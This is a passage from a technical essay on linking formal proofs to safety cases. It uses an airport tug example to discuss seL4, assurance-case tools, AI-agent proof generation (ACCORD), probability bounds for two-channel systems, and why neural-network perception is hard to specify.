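5. This is a result about the abstract specification. Refinement carries it over to the C code and, on Armv7, to the compiled kernel.

The team then has to argue that this result expresses the claim. If the camera's driver runs as a separate component, the policy must also isolate it from the controller. If another program copies the brake command from the controller to the brakes, that program's memory has to be part of x. "Alter" does not include "delay", so the safety case needs a separate claim about timing.

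The remaining claims come from the proof assumptions and from step 1. For each, the table gives possible evidence and a change that should make the team recheck the claim.

| Claim about the real tug | Possible evidence | Reopen after |
|---|---|---|
| The policy forbids everything it should | Review of the policy against the tug's design | A new component or channel |
| The capabilities match the policy at start-up | The capDL description and, on Armv7, the proof about start-up | A change to that description |
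| The kernel is a verified version in a verified configuration | Build record, compared with the seL4 Foundation's list | A kernel update or a switch to several cores |
| The tug boots this kernel into a valid state | Signature check on the kernel file, review and tests of the boot code | A new boot loader or circuit board |
| The processor and memory behave as the model predicts | The chip maker's list of known faults, error-correcting memory, Rowhammer tests | A new chip or memory supplier |
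| The kernel's assembly code, cache handling and own memory accesses behave as the proofs assume | Code review, tests on the tug's own board | A kernel update or a new chip |
| The camera writes images only into the vision software's memory | A verified driver, or tests of the hardware that restricts the camera | A new camera or driver |
| Isabelle accepts the proofs for this version | A fresh run of the proofs | A kernel update |

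The assumption about timing channels isn't in the table because only confidentiality depends on it. Working out the link therefore also saves the team some effort.

A team that can't find good evidence for the claim about the camera could buy a camera that sends its images through the processor, or give the brake controller its own computer after all.

### Generating the argument from a proof

Writing out all these claims by hand takes time, and people forget some of them. Researchers have automated different parts of the work.

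Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at the University of York, treat the proof as one item of evidence for people to judge, with a supporting argument that explains why reviewers should trust the analysis behind it. Denney and Pai automate the writing of such arguments in *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*. An engineer describes the reasoning behind a formal tool once, as a pattern with blanks, and software fills in the blanks with the tool's output. For seL4, the pattern could contain the left-hand column of the table, which would remind engineers building a different vehicle to consider the camera.

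Basir (2010), in *Safety Cases for the Formal Verification of Automatically Generated Code*, derives the argument from the proof itself. The code is produced by code generators, programs that nobody has shown to be reliable. One property to be proved is that the code gives every variable a value before using it. For the tug's controller, the argument would have a claim for each variable, such as the wheel speed. Each of these would be supported by a claim for every path through the code that leads to a use of the variable, such as the path after a normal reading and the path after the sensor fails to respond. A theorem prover supplies the evidence for each path, and a final layer gives reasons to believe the proofs are sound.

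Basir's method can also turn a proof into a GSN diagram one rule at a time. If the proof derives "p and q" from p and q separately, the diagram has "p and q" as a goal, with p and q as its two subgoals. The method then merges runs of small steps, since a diagram with every step of a real proof would be very hard to read.

Basir, Denney and Fischer's *Deriving Safety Cases for the Formal Safety Certification of Automatically Generated Code* points out that the evidence still comes from the proofs, not the diagram. The diagram clearly shows reviewers the assumptions and outside dependencies that the proof uses. An assumption hidden in the model, such as the absence of time in seL4's model, would not appear in the diagram unless somebody added it.

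### Checking the argument and the proof in one document

Foster and colleagues put the safety argument and the proofs into the same Isabelle file. Their language, Isabelle/SACM, follows SACM, a standard format for assurance cases. Claims remain in English but can link to theorems. Isabelle checks that each linked item exists and is of the right kind. If a change breaks a proof, the link to it fails, and so does everything in the argument that depends on that link.

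Their example is Tokeneer, a system that controls the door to a secure area. A visitor presents a card and, in most cases, a fingerprint. The researchers modelled the system with 60 state variables and 38 main operations, then proved three of its six security requirements.

The hardest of the three is, roughly, that the door unlocks only for a visitor with valid credentials or for a guard. To prove it, the researchers calculated the weakest precondition of unlocking, the exact condition that must hold beforehand for the next operation to unlock the door. For a visitor, the system must be in the state "waiting for the visitor to remove the card", and the card must be gone. They then needed an invariant that the system is in this state only if it has read a valid authorisation certificate or a matching fingerprint. Attempting the proof revealed that the original specification had omitted this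 invariant.

Isabelle doesn't check that a theorem means the same as the English claim it is linked to. Someone could link "The vision software cannot write to the controller's memory" to the theorem x = x, and Isabelle would report no error. In the Tokeneer case, the claim that the formal version of the door requirement is valid has the status "assumed", and people have to review it separately.

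Another of the three requirements shows why this review is necessary. The English version allows changes to the configuration only while an administrator is logged on. The theorem is that no operation changes the configuration when no administrator's card is in the reader. It doesn't cover the case where the card is in the reader but its owner has not logged on, though the system may well handle that case correctly.

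### Deriving the argument from a design model

Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014) developed Resolute, a language for assurance cases, for DARPA's HACMS aircraft. Their approach starts from the design of the whole system. Engineers describe the aircraft's hardware, programs and connections in a modelling language called AADL, and write rules for what justifies each kind of claim. Resolute then searches for an argument by applying the rules to the model.

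One claim about the quadcopter was that its motor controller receives only messages that have passed through the decryption component. The rule for this claim traces each connection back to its source. In one version of the design, a safety controller could send messages to the motors directly. The engineers had changed only the model, not the rules, and Resolute reported that the claim had failed. The rules also transferred fairly well to the model of the real aircraft, which had seven times as many software components. The main change to the rules was to handle loops in the data flow.

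The argument can only be as good as the rules. Gacek and colleagues give this example of a rule for the claim that other programs cannot alter a program's memory:

`memory_protected(p) <= property_lookup(p, OS) = "seL4"`

The rule accepts the claim whenever the model lists seL4 as the operating system. For the tug, it would accept an unverified configuration of seL4 with a camera that can write anywhere in memory. A better rule would add a condition for each row of the table, and Resolute could then check the conditions that depend on the design, such as the number of processor cores. Gacek and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is valid only relative to the user's rules, and that experts still have to review it.

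### From hazards to formal requirements

The tools so far take the formal requirement as given. A 2021 study of an inspection rover started at an earlier stage, with a hazard analysis. The rover moves around a grid and inspects places that are hotter than expected. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes how the researchers used a tool called AdvoCATE to analyse the hazards and build the assurance case. They then wrote 28 requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that translates restricted English into logic, and verified them with several other tools. One part of the rover, for instance, must choose the hottest location as its next goal unless the battery needs charging. Restricted English is easier than a formula for an engineer to compare with the original requirement, which helps in arguing that the theorem expresses the claim.

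Yan, Foster and colleagues also automate this translation in *Model-based Generation of Hazard-driven Arguments and Formal Verification Evidence for Assurance Cases*. In their example, a spreadsheet of hazards contains the requirement that the operator can take control of the system when needed. Their software turns this requirement into a claim, then translates the claim into a formal statement that the state "operator control" is reachable. A model checker, which automatically explores every state of a model, confirms the statement, and the result becomes evidence for the claim.

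But "reachable" only means that some sequence of events leads to that state. A robot that handed over control once and then refused forever would pass. The original requirement includes the words "when required", which means every time. Automation makes this sort of mistake easier to overlook, because the claim, the formal statement and the evidence all appear in the right places.

### ACCORD

ACCORD uses AI agents to write specifications and proofs for existing C libraries, and leaves the comparison with the requirements to people. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Function Contracts and Beyond*, describe an assurance case with four relations:

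1. A standard tool translates the C code into Clight, a simplified form of C with a precise mathematical meaning.
2. Proofs in Rocq show that each function satisfies its contract, which states what the function may assume when another program calls it and what it guarantees in return.
3. For most libraries, further proofs show that the contracts fit together over sequences of calls.
4. People judge whether the contracts and the permitted sequences match the requirements.

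The third relation matters because contracts can be true but too weak. Suppose the code satisfies a contract that guarantees only that adding an item to a list produces some list. The function that counts the items requires the list to be short enough for the count to fit in an integer, and a caller can't prove this from the contract. ACCORD therefore builds a protocol that describes which calls are allowed in each state and the state that results. It also proves that at least one allowed sequence of calls uses every public function, which rules out a protocol that is safe only because it forbids every call.

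The agents first write the contracts in English, starting from what callers need. After a person reviews them, the agents translate them into Rocq and then write the proofs. A failed proof may expose a bad contract, so the agents can revise the contract, but they must justify the change against the English version. A person reviews the final result.

Li and colleagues tested ACCORD on seven cases with 259 functions.

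| Case | Lines of C | Functions | Properties proved | Estimated human review (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | 135 | 10 | Memory safety, call sequences | 0.17 |
| Search tree, first version | 287 | 12 | Memory safety | 3.62 |
| AES encryption | 360 | 10 | Memory safety, call sequences | 0.57 |
| Classic McEliece encryption | 2,698 | 138 | Memory safety, call sequences | 4.00 |
| SHA-256/224 hashing | 1,418 | 25 | Memory safety, call sequences | 7.29 |
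| ML-DSA digital signatures | 1,502 | 55 | Memory safety, correct results | 8.00 |
| Search tree, second version | 226 | 9 | All three | 2.00 |

The proofs and specifications contain about 500,000 lines of Rocq and took up to 2,700 hours of machine time. ACCORD proved all 25 functions in the hashing library. A general coding agent with the same AI model proved 11, or 19 when it had a feature that kept it working towards a goal. The researchers ran each system only once.

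The review times are impressive but may be too short. Four hours for the 138 functions in Classic McEliece is less than two minutes per function, which is not much time to judge a contract for cryptographic code, even if the reviewers skipped many of the internal functions. The times are estimates, the reviewers had varying experience, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a review can miss omissions. Planting errors in some of the contracts and counting how many the reviewers caught would help show how reliable the reviews are.

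A review caught at least one real bug, in a library for digital signatures. One function chose the algorithm and set the required length of a random value to 16 bytes. Another checked the random value's length and stored it. Before the algorithm was chosen, the required length was zero, so the second function accepted an empty value. If the caller then chose the algorithm, a third function copied 16 bytes from that empty value. ACCORD's contract for the second function required callers to choose the algorithm first, which would have made the unsafe sequence illegal and let the proof succeed. The code didn't enforce that order, so the condition led the reviewer to the bug. The library's developers have since fixed it.

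A safety case that used one of these proofs would still need claims about the proof's assumptions. For example, the Clight model ignores C's restrictions on using a pointer of one type to access data of another. Compilers can use those restrictions to make programs faster, so the guarantee holds only if the engineers switch that optimisation off. The safety case would therefore need a claim that the optimisation is off, with the build record as evidence.

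### What to recheck after a change

A link between a proof and a claim holds for particular versions of the code, the model and the machine. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a safety argument as a web of dependencies that even a small change in how operators behave can affect. What the tug's team has to recheck depends on what has changed.

The manufacturer will probably retrain the neural network often. The integrity theorem holds for any program, so retraining does not affect the link about writing to the controller's memory, but the claim that the network's distances are correct needs new support. If the team changes the brake controller, it has to rerun the refinement proof for that program. ACCORD similarly limits such work. When a function's body changes, the function needs a new proof, but its callers' proofs remain valid if its contract stays the same.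 If the contract changes, ACCORD rechecks everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

When the model or specification changes, people have to reread the theorem as well as rerun the proofs. Suppose an engineer can't get the braking proof to work after an update and adds the hypothesis "the wheels do not slip". The theorem keeps its name, the proof succeeds, and a link in Isabelle/SACM still works, but the safety case now needs a new claim that the wheels do not slip.

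A change in the environment, such as an airport repaving its apron with smoother concrete, alters no files and causes no proof to fail. The team will notice only if someone reports it or the tug's measurements reveal it.

Recent work on continuous assurance tries to detect all these changes and update the safety case during a system's life. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao attaches each safety result to a cryptographic hash of the file it describes, such as a trained model. The hash changes if anyone alters the file, so an old result can't be mistaken for one about the new version. Software then blocks the release if the results don't meet a written policy.

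The rules for combining results need their own justification, however. Zhao suggests that if two models score 0.8 and 0.6 on a robustness test, a conservative score for the pair voting together might be 0.6. But if the pair answers only when both models agree, it might be right on as few as 40% of the inputs, since the first model can be wrong on 20% and the second on a different 40%.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) also covers changes in the environment. Its example is a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. When an engineer changes a probabilistic model of the robot or gets new results from the model, software regenerates the corresponding part of the argument. Engineers still have to link the results about the robot's control logic by hand.

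During operation, monitors would check the assumptions and mark a claim as reopened if one of its assumptions fails. After an update, the team would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use cost estimates to decide which evidence to renew first. Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far put only the design stage into practice, so nobody yet knows how well the later stages would work on a real robot.

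A monitor on the tug could compare each stop with the assumed deceleration of 2 m/s². If the new concrete allows only 1.7 m/s², a tug moving at 4 m/s needs about 6.7 metres to stop instead of 6. If the first hard stop is for a parked truck, the monitor reopens the claim only after the collision. Monitoring works better if it can detect a gradual decline in braking during gentle stops, before the margin is gone.

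### What credit standards give to proofs

Aviation and computer security both have rules for how much a proof counts towards certification.

DO-333 is the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software. It lets a manufacturer use formal analysis to meet some objectives that would otherwise require reviews or tests, such as showing that code complies with its requirements. The manufacturer has to use a notation with a precise meaning, justify the claim that the method is sound, and state and justify the assumptions. Some tests on the actual computer are still necessary because the proof depends on a model of it. The tools may also need approval, and Tan explains that the strictness of this process depends on how much harm an error in the tool could do.

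DO-333 gives no credit for proofs that the requirements are right. Designers add some requirements, called derived requirements, during development. According to DO-333, as quoted by Foster and colleagues, formal methods cannot show that these are correctly defined, and "this should be achieved by review". For the tug, one such requirement might be that the controller brakes if it receives no distance for 0.3 seconds. A proof can show that the code follows this rule, but people have to decide whether 0.3 seconds is short enough.

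The Common Criteria grade the assurance of security products from EAL1 to EAL7, and formal methods count mainly at the top grades. At EAL7, developers must provide a formal model of the security policy and a formal treatment of the design, but they don't have to prove that the code matches the design. The seL4 proofs do show this for the seL4 code, but the scheme has no grade above EAL7 for products with such a proof.

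A grade also gives little information about which theorems have been proved. Tokeneer reached EAL5 after an independent assessment, although its developers had argued only semi-formally that the specification met the security requirements. Foster and colleagues later proved three of those requirements.

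## How much confidence a proof adds

Neither DO-333 nor the Common Criteria gives a figure for how much less likely a system is to fail if its code has been proved correct. Engineers need one when a system must meet a numerical limit on failures, because they have to combine the proof with test results and the failure rates of parts like brakes. A theorem is certain only given its assumptions, so the figure depends on how likely those assumptions are to be true.

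### What testing can show about rare failures

A demand is an occasion on which a safety system has to act, such as an obstacle in the tug's path. Suppose the tug fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the others. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below a bound b, the team needs so many tests that a tug with p = b would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

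(1 − b)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − b) ≈ 3/b.

The 200 successful stops in the tug's test report therefore show only that it fails on fewer than about 1.5% of demands. Showing that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 stops without a failure, or about 50 hours at one stop a minute. Showing fewer than 1 in 10,000 would take 29,956 stops, or three weeks without a break, and fewer than 1 in a billion would take about 5,700 years. The tests also have to resemble real operation, and somebody has to be able to tell whether each one succeeded.

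In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure condition should normally occur less than once in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this limit isn't excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate that testing a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight would take an expected 1.14 million years to produce one failure with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. The exception is a system that receives inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time, but flight controls and tugs receive inputs many times a second.

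Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining bugs appear less and less often. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model of this process to data from one program. The model predicted that the program would meet the aviation limit after 23 repairs, and that finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years.

Separate teams can also write several versions of a program and have the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in 10⁵ hours. If failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. But if they fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, and anyone who assumed independence would greatly overestimate the system's safety. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

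### The probability that a component is perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, ask how likely it is that a component has no dangerous faults. They call a component perfect if it will never fail in its operating domain. Only violations of critical safety properties count as failures, so a perfect component can still violate a minor requirement.

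The probability that a component ever fails is at most the probability that it is imperfect. If a component has a 99% chance of being perfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 1%, for any number of demands. Perfection is a much stronger property than a low failure rate, because a component that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands is almost certain to fail at some point in 100,000.

A program either is perfect or isn't. To give its perfection a probability, Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that the same development process might have produced for the same problem. The probability of imperfection is the share of those programs that have a dangerous fault.

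A valid proof is evidence of perfection but doesn't guarantee it. The tug's brake controller could provably follow its rule and still fail because the rule doesn't account for bends.

### The bound for two channels

The idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of it was correct, so it was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

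A tug could have a similar arrangement. Channel A is the camera, the neural network and the brake controller. Channel B is a laser scanner with a short, verified program that brakes when anything ahead is too close. The tug fails to stop only if both channels fail on the same demand.

Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby's derivation goes like this:

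1. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. So P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
2. By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).
3. B's imperfection is a fact about B as a whole and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. So, once we know pA, learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A fails on this demand: P(A fails | B is imperfect) = pA.
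4. Therefore P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

If A fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about 300,000 failure-free demands, while showing A's failure rate takes only about 3,000. The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

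Step 3 would be wrong if pB were B's failure rate. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, perhaps because of heavy rain at night, and each channel fails on a tenth of these and on no others. Each channel then fails on 1 in 1,000 demands overall, and multiplying these rates gives 1 in a million. But the channels fail together on a hundredth of the hard demands, which is 1 in 10,000 of all demands.

### One wrong assumption that affects both channels

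The two channels use the same brakes, and both assume a deceleration of 2 m/s². If the real tug cannot achieve this, both channels may brake exactly when their rules require and the tug will still hit the truck. Littlewood and Rushby allow for such shared faults with a probability C. They assume that if a shared fault exists, the system fails on every demand:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

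With pA = 1/1,000 and pB = 1/100, the bound changes as follows.

| Probability of a shared fault (C) | Bound on system failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 9,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 990 |

In the last row, the second channel does not improve the bound. In the row above, a better proof would hardly help, because reducing pB from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 only improves the bound to about 1 in 9,900. The team would do better to measure the brakes on wet concrete.

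Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and conservative value for C. This follows a British practice called a claim limit, under which assessors reject claims below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 because some doubt about the basic requirements always remains.

An Airbus A340 incident in February 2005 is a real case of a shared fault. Two engines stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers were responsible for moving fuel between tanks. Both had known faults, and the one that the system rated healthier could not send commands to the pumps. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The designers' method of judging whether a fuel computer was healthy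 was wrong, and that mistake disabled both the pumping and the alarm.

### Where the probability of perfection comes from

Nobody can measure pB. Littlewood and Rushby think values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed channel. They chose 1 in 100 for their example because nobody had experience assessing such probabilities. The value should depend on how much of the channel the proof covers, how complex the channel is, and how far assessors trust the formalisation and the tools.

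Splitting the doubt into parts shows what a proof contributes. For illustration, suppose assessors put the chance that channel B's code violates its specification at 10%, the chance that the specification omits something critical at 1%, and the chance that the hardware breaks one of the proof's assumptions at 1%. The probability that at least one of these problems exists is at most their sum, 12%. A machine-checked proof removes nearly all of the 10%, which lowers that bound to about 2%. Whatever the numbers, more proofs about the same code cannot reduce the other two risks, but reviewing the specification and testing the assumptions can. Littlewood and Strigini recommend a similar approach, in which assessors estimate the probability that each assumption holds and suppose that the system fails whenever one does not.

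A track record would be a firmer basis for confidence than opinion, but it would have to be long. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and we had no prior opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it succeeds next time. To get 99%, we would need 98 comparable verified components, all of them perfect. Nobody has such a record, and even years of faultless service would not prove a component perfect. The record of whole systems is also discouraging. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in all three of the verified prototypes they examined, though not in the verified protocols.

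Since pB is a judgement, we need a way to use it without assuming more than we know. Ordinary Bayesian statistics starts from a complete prior distribution, which specifies how likely each possible failure rate is before testing. Few experts could honestly supply one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) instead starts from the few beliefs an expert can state. Conservative Bayesian methods then take the worst result across all priors that fit those beliefs.

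For example, suppose an expert believes that channel B is perfect with probability θ and has no view about its failure rate if it isn't. B then passes n representative tests. If an imperfect B fails with probability p on each demand, the probability that B fails on the next demand is

(1 − θ) p (1 − p)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

The worst value of p is about 1/n, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure during the tests and a much lower one adds little to the probability of a future failure. With θ = 0.99 and n = 3,000, the probability of failure on the next demand is at most about 1.2 in a million. Without the belief in perfection, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives about 1 in 3,000 from the same tests. Combining testing with evidence of perfection therefore supports a much stronger claim than testing alone. But with θ = 0.9 the bound rises to about 13 in a million,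 so the result still depends heavily on the expert's judgement.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends these methods to calculate the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends them to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", which should help when assessors don't believe that any software is perfect.

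*Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a rule for assessors who are unsure of both pA and pB: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If we are 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is too, we can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. The rule works even if the two doubts are related, as they would be if a failure of A in testing made assessors wonder whether the developers understood the requirements for either channel.

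### The dispute over numbers in safety arguments

Some researchers want to go further and calculate confidence in the top claim of a whole safety case. Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve techniques for doing this in a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Most of the proposals included an example in which the technique gave a plausible number, but few had evidence from experiments or past projects that the numbers could be trusted. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the examples, then changed the inputs to see if the results still made sense.

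Techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument often give implausible results. Graydon and Holloway tested one technique on an argument that depended on a complete list of hazards. When they reduced confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Techniques that take averages can give different results for the same evidence. If a claim rests on two subclaims with confidence 95% and 50%, the average is 72.5%. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten, each with confidence 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. A single very weak subclaim can also have little effect on the average if there are many strong ones. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should recommend these techniques for deciding whether to put a critical system into service until someone has validated them.

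Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these results come from calculating confidence in an argument that is already unsound. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first look for defeaters and check that every claim is justified, so they would reject a hazard list with 0.01% confidence before calculating confidence in the whole argument. For arguments that pass, they multiply confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the side-claim. With 90% confidence in the subclaims and 85% in the hazard list, the result is 76.5%, which seems much more reasonable. Bloomfield and Rushby dismiss the example with ten subclaims as contrived, because evidence split into ten parts should give less confidence in each part.

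They also use different formulas for different kinds of argument. When two independent kinds of evidence support the same claim, the formula multiplies the doubt left by each. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code and static analysis gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

This formula can also produce strange results. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that reviewers are only 90% confident that the two kinds of evidence are independent enough, which reduces the result to 89.5%. That is less than the 95% from testing alone, so the team could apparently increase its confidence by discarding the static analysis. This happens because the formula treats both kinds of evidence as worthless if they are not independent enough. That is acceptable for a cautious lower limit, but 89.5% is a poor estimate of how confident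 the team should be.

Bloomfield and Rushby defend numbers partly because words can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. They accept that numbers can mislead as well, as when NASA managers relied on low risk estimates before the Challenger disaster despite their engineers' concerns. They recommend using numbers to compare arguments and decide where more evidence is worth gathering, but only after reviewers have judged the argument sound. This restriction is sensible but does not provide the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Their criticism applies less to the two-channel bound because the bound follows from the laws of probability, although its inputs are still judgements.

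One of Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas is useful even with rough inputs. Let P be the probability that the safety argument is correct, R₁ the risk if it is and R₂ the risk if it isn't. The overall risk is

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂.

Suppose we are 99% confident in an argument that the tug fails on 1 in 100,000 demands, and think the tug would fail on 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. The overall chance of failure is then about 1 in 9,100 per demand, and over 90% of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong.

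### Confidence in a safety case for frontier AI

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett, Fox and Krook, tests these ideas on an argument that an advanced AI model cannot give significant help with cyberattacks. The researchers found it difficult to put numbers on their confidence, though the attempt helped them improve the safety case.

One part of the case is the claim that the developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The researchers gave their confidence in each of its three subclaims: the developer detects any new kind of attack within a day (48%), updates the safety case within five more days (81%), and takes the system offline within a day after the top claim becomes false (56%). Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example. Each step matters only if the earlier ones succeed, so the right calculation is the product, 0.48 ×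 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%. Adding the doubts instead would leave no confidence, since they total more than 100%. Even if the inputs are rough, 22% is far too low for a safeguard people intend to rely on, and detection is the weakest step.

To make such estimates easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise their answers, with language models in place of the experts. Other people can rerun such a panel and inspect its reasoning, which is harder with human experts. But the models may share blind spots, so close agreement among them is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

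## Why learned components are hard to specify

The proofs so far are about programs whose purpose somebody could write down. For the tug's neural network, nobody can yet state the theorem, let alone judge how much confidence a proof of it would add. A short argument suggests that this is unavoidable:

1. A proof of correctness needs a specification of what the component must do.
2. Engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians, for example, because nobody can write a specification of what a pedestrian looks like.
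3. Therefore nobody can prove that the network does its main job correctly.

Proving that a learned component does its job requires a specification of that job, since without one there is no theorem to prove. But a proof that covers only part of the job needs a specification of only that part.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) defend something like premise 2 in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that if somebody could formally specify what to detect, a programmer could turn the specification into a detector and would not need machine learning. This does not hold in general, because engineers also train networks for jobs they can already program. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It replaces an algorithm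 that needs much more computation, so engineers can compare the two.

Premise 2 is much more plausible for perception. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues consider it very hard, and perhaps impossible, to formally specify a task that mimics human perception.

### From a scene to an image

The braking theorem assumes that the network's estimate never exceeds the true distance. This is easy to state in terms of the world, but the network receives an image, not a scene. Let s be a scene, dist(s) the true distance to the nearest obstacle, R(s) the image the camera produces, and f(x) the network's estimate for image x. The requirement is then:

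for every scene s in the operating domain, f(R(s)) ≤ dist(s).

A useful specification also has to limit how far the estimate can fall below the true value, or a network that always outputs zero would satisfy it.

Seshia and colleagues call R "rendering". To prove the requirement, someone would have to define R mathematically, including the lens, the sensor, the paint on every truck and the rain. A simulator contains an approximation of R, but a theorem about simulated images applies to the real apron only as far as the simulator is accurate.

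A condition on pixel values alone cannot specify the correct distance, because a truck 40 metres away and a scale model of it 4 metres away can produce the same image in a single camera. If the network outputs 40, the tug may hit the model, and if it outputs 4, the tug brakes for a distant truck. The specification therefore has to include an assumption about the world, such as that there are no model trucks on the apron.

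So the argument's conclusion holds for the tug's network, at least for now. Researchers have looked for smaller things to specify.

### Specifying some properties

Engineers can write down some properties of a network without defining its whole job. These properties usually have the same form as specifications of ordinary programs, P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y), with a condition on the input and one on the output. For the tug, every steering angle must be one the wheels can reach, and every distance must be between zero and the camera's maximum range.

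Other properties come from knowledge of the application. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a loan-approval network, which should not reject an applicant if it would accept an otherwise identical applicant with a lower income. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) uses physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, to specify networks that predict how physical systems behave.

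At 4 m/s and five images a second, the tug's distance to a stationary obstacle cannot shrink by more than 0.8 metres between images, unless a new obstacle comes into view. It would be hard to prove that the network's outputs stay within this limit, because we would have to define which pairs of pixel arrays can follow one another. But a simple program could check the limit while the tug is driving.

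These properties can expose a badly broken network, but they don't require a network to do its main job. A network that outputs 40 metres for every image satisfies all the properties given above for the tug.

### Relating outputs on similar inputs

Much of the research on verifying neural networks is about robustness, the property that similar inputs produce similar outputs. Researchers study robustness because of adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer.

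Local robustness is about one image. For a photograph x₀ from the tug's camera, it could require:

if no pixel of x differs from x₀ by more than ε, then |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ 0.5 m.

This property can be stated without defining an obstacle, and software can prove it for some networks. But it ensures that the output is stable, not that it is accurate. If x₀ shows a truck at 5 metres and the network outputs 40 metres, the theorem guarantees only that the network also outputs about 40 metres for nearly identical photographs.

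Global robustness extends the requirement to every pair of similar images, so it compares two runs, as seL4's confidentiality theorem does. For a network that outputs only "clear" or "blocked", the property is too strict if similar images must always get the same label. We could change a photograph of a clear apron into one of a blocked apron in thousands of tiny steps. The label would have to stay the same at every step, so the first and last photographs would share a label. Only a network that gives every image the same label satisfies the property. A sensible version has to allow the label to change somewhere, which leaves the original problem of deciding where.

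Similar scenes can also have very different pixels. When the tug moves a few centimetres, the edge of a white truck shifts across a dark background, and some pixels jump from 20 to 240 on a scale of 0 to 255. A theorem with ε = 8 doesn't cover the new image, although a person would see the same scene. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) notes that the effects of weather often don't fit any simple rule for altering pixels either. It suggests that generative models could learn such changes from data, so that a proof could cover them. How well the theorem applied to real weather would then depend on how accurately the generative model reproduced its effects.

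Seshia and colleagues propose comparing scenes instead. If scenes s and s′ are similar, then f(R(s)) and f(R(s′)) should be similar too. This is closer to what the tug's team wants, but the specification again depends on R.

### Treating the data as the specification

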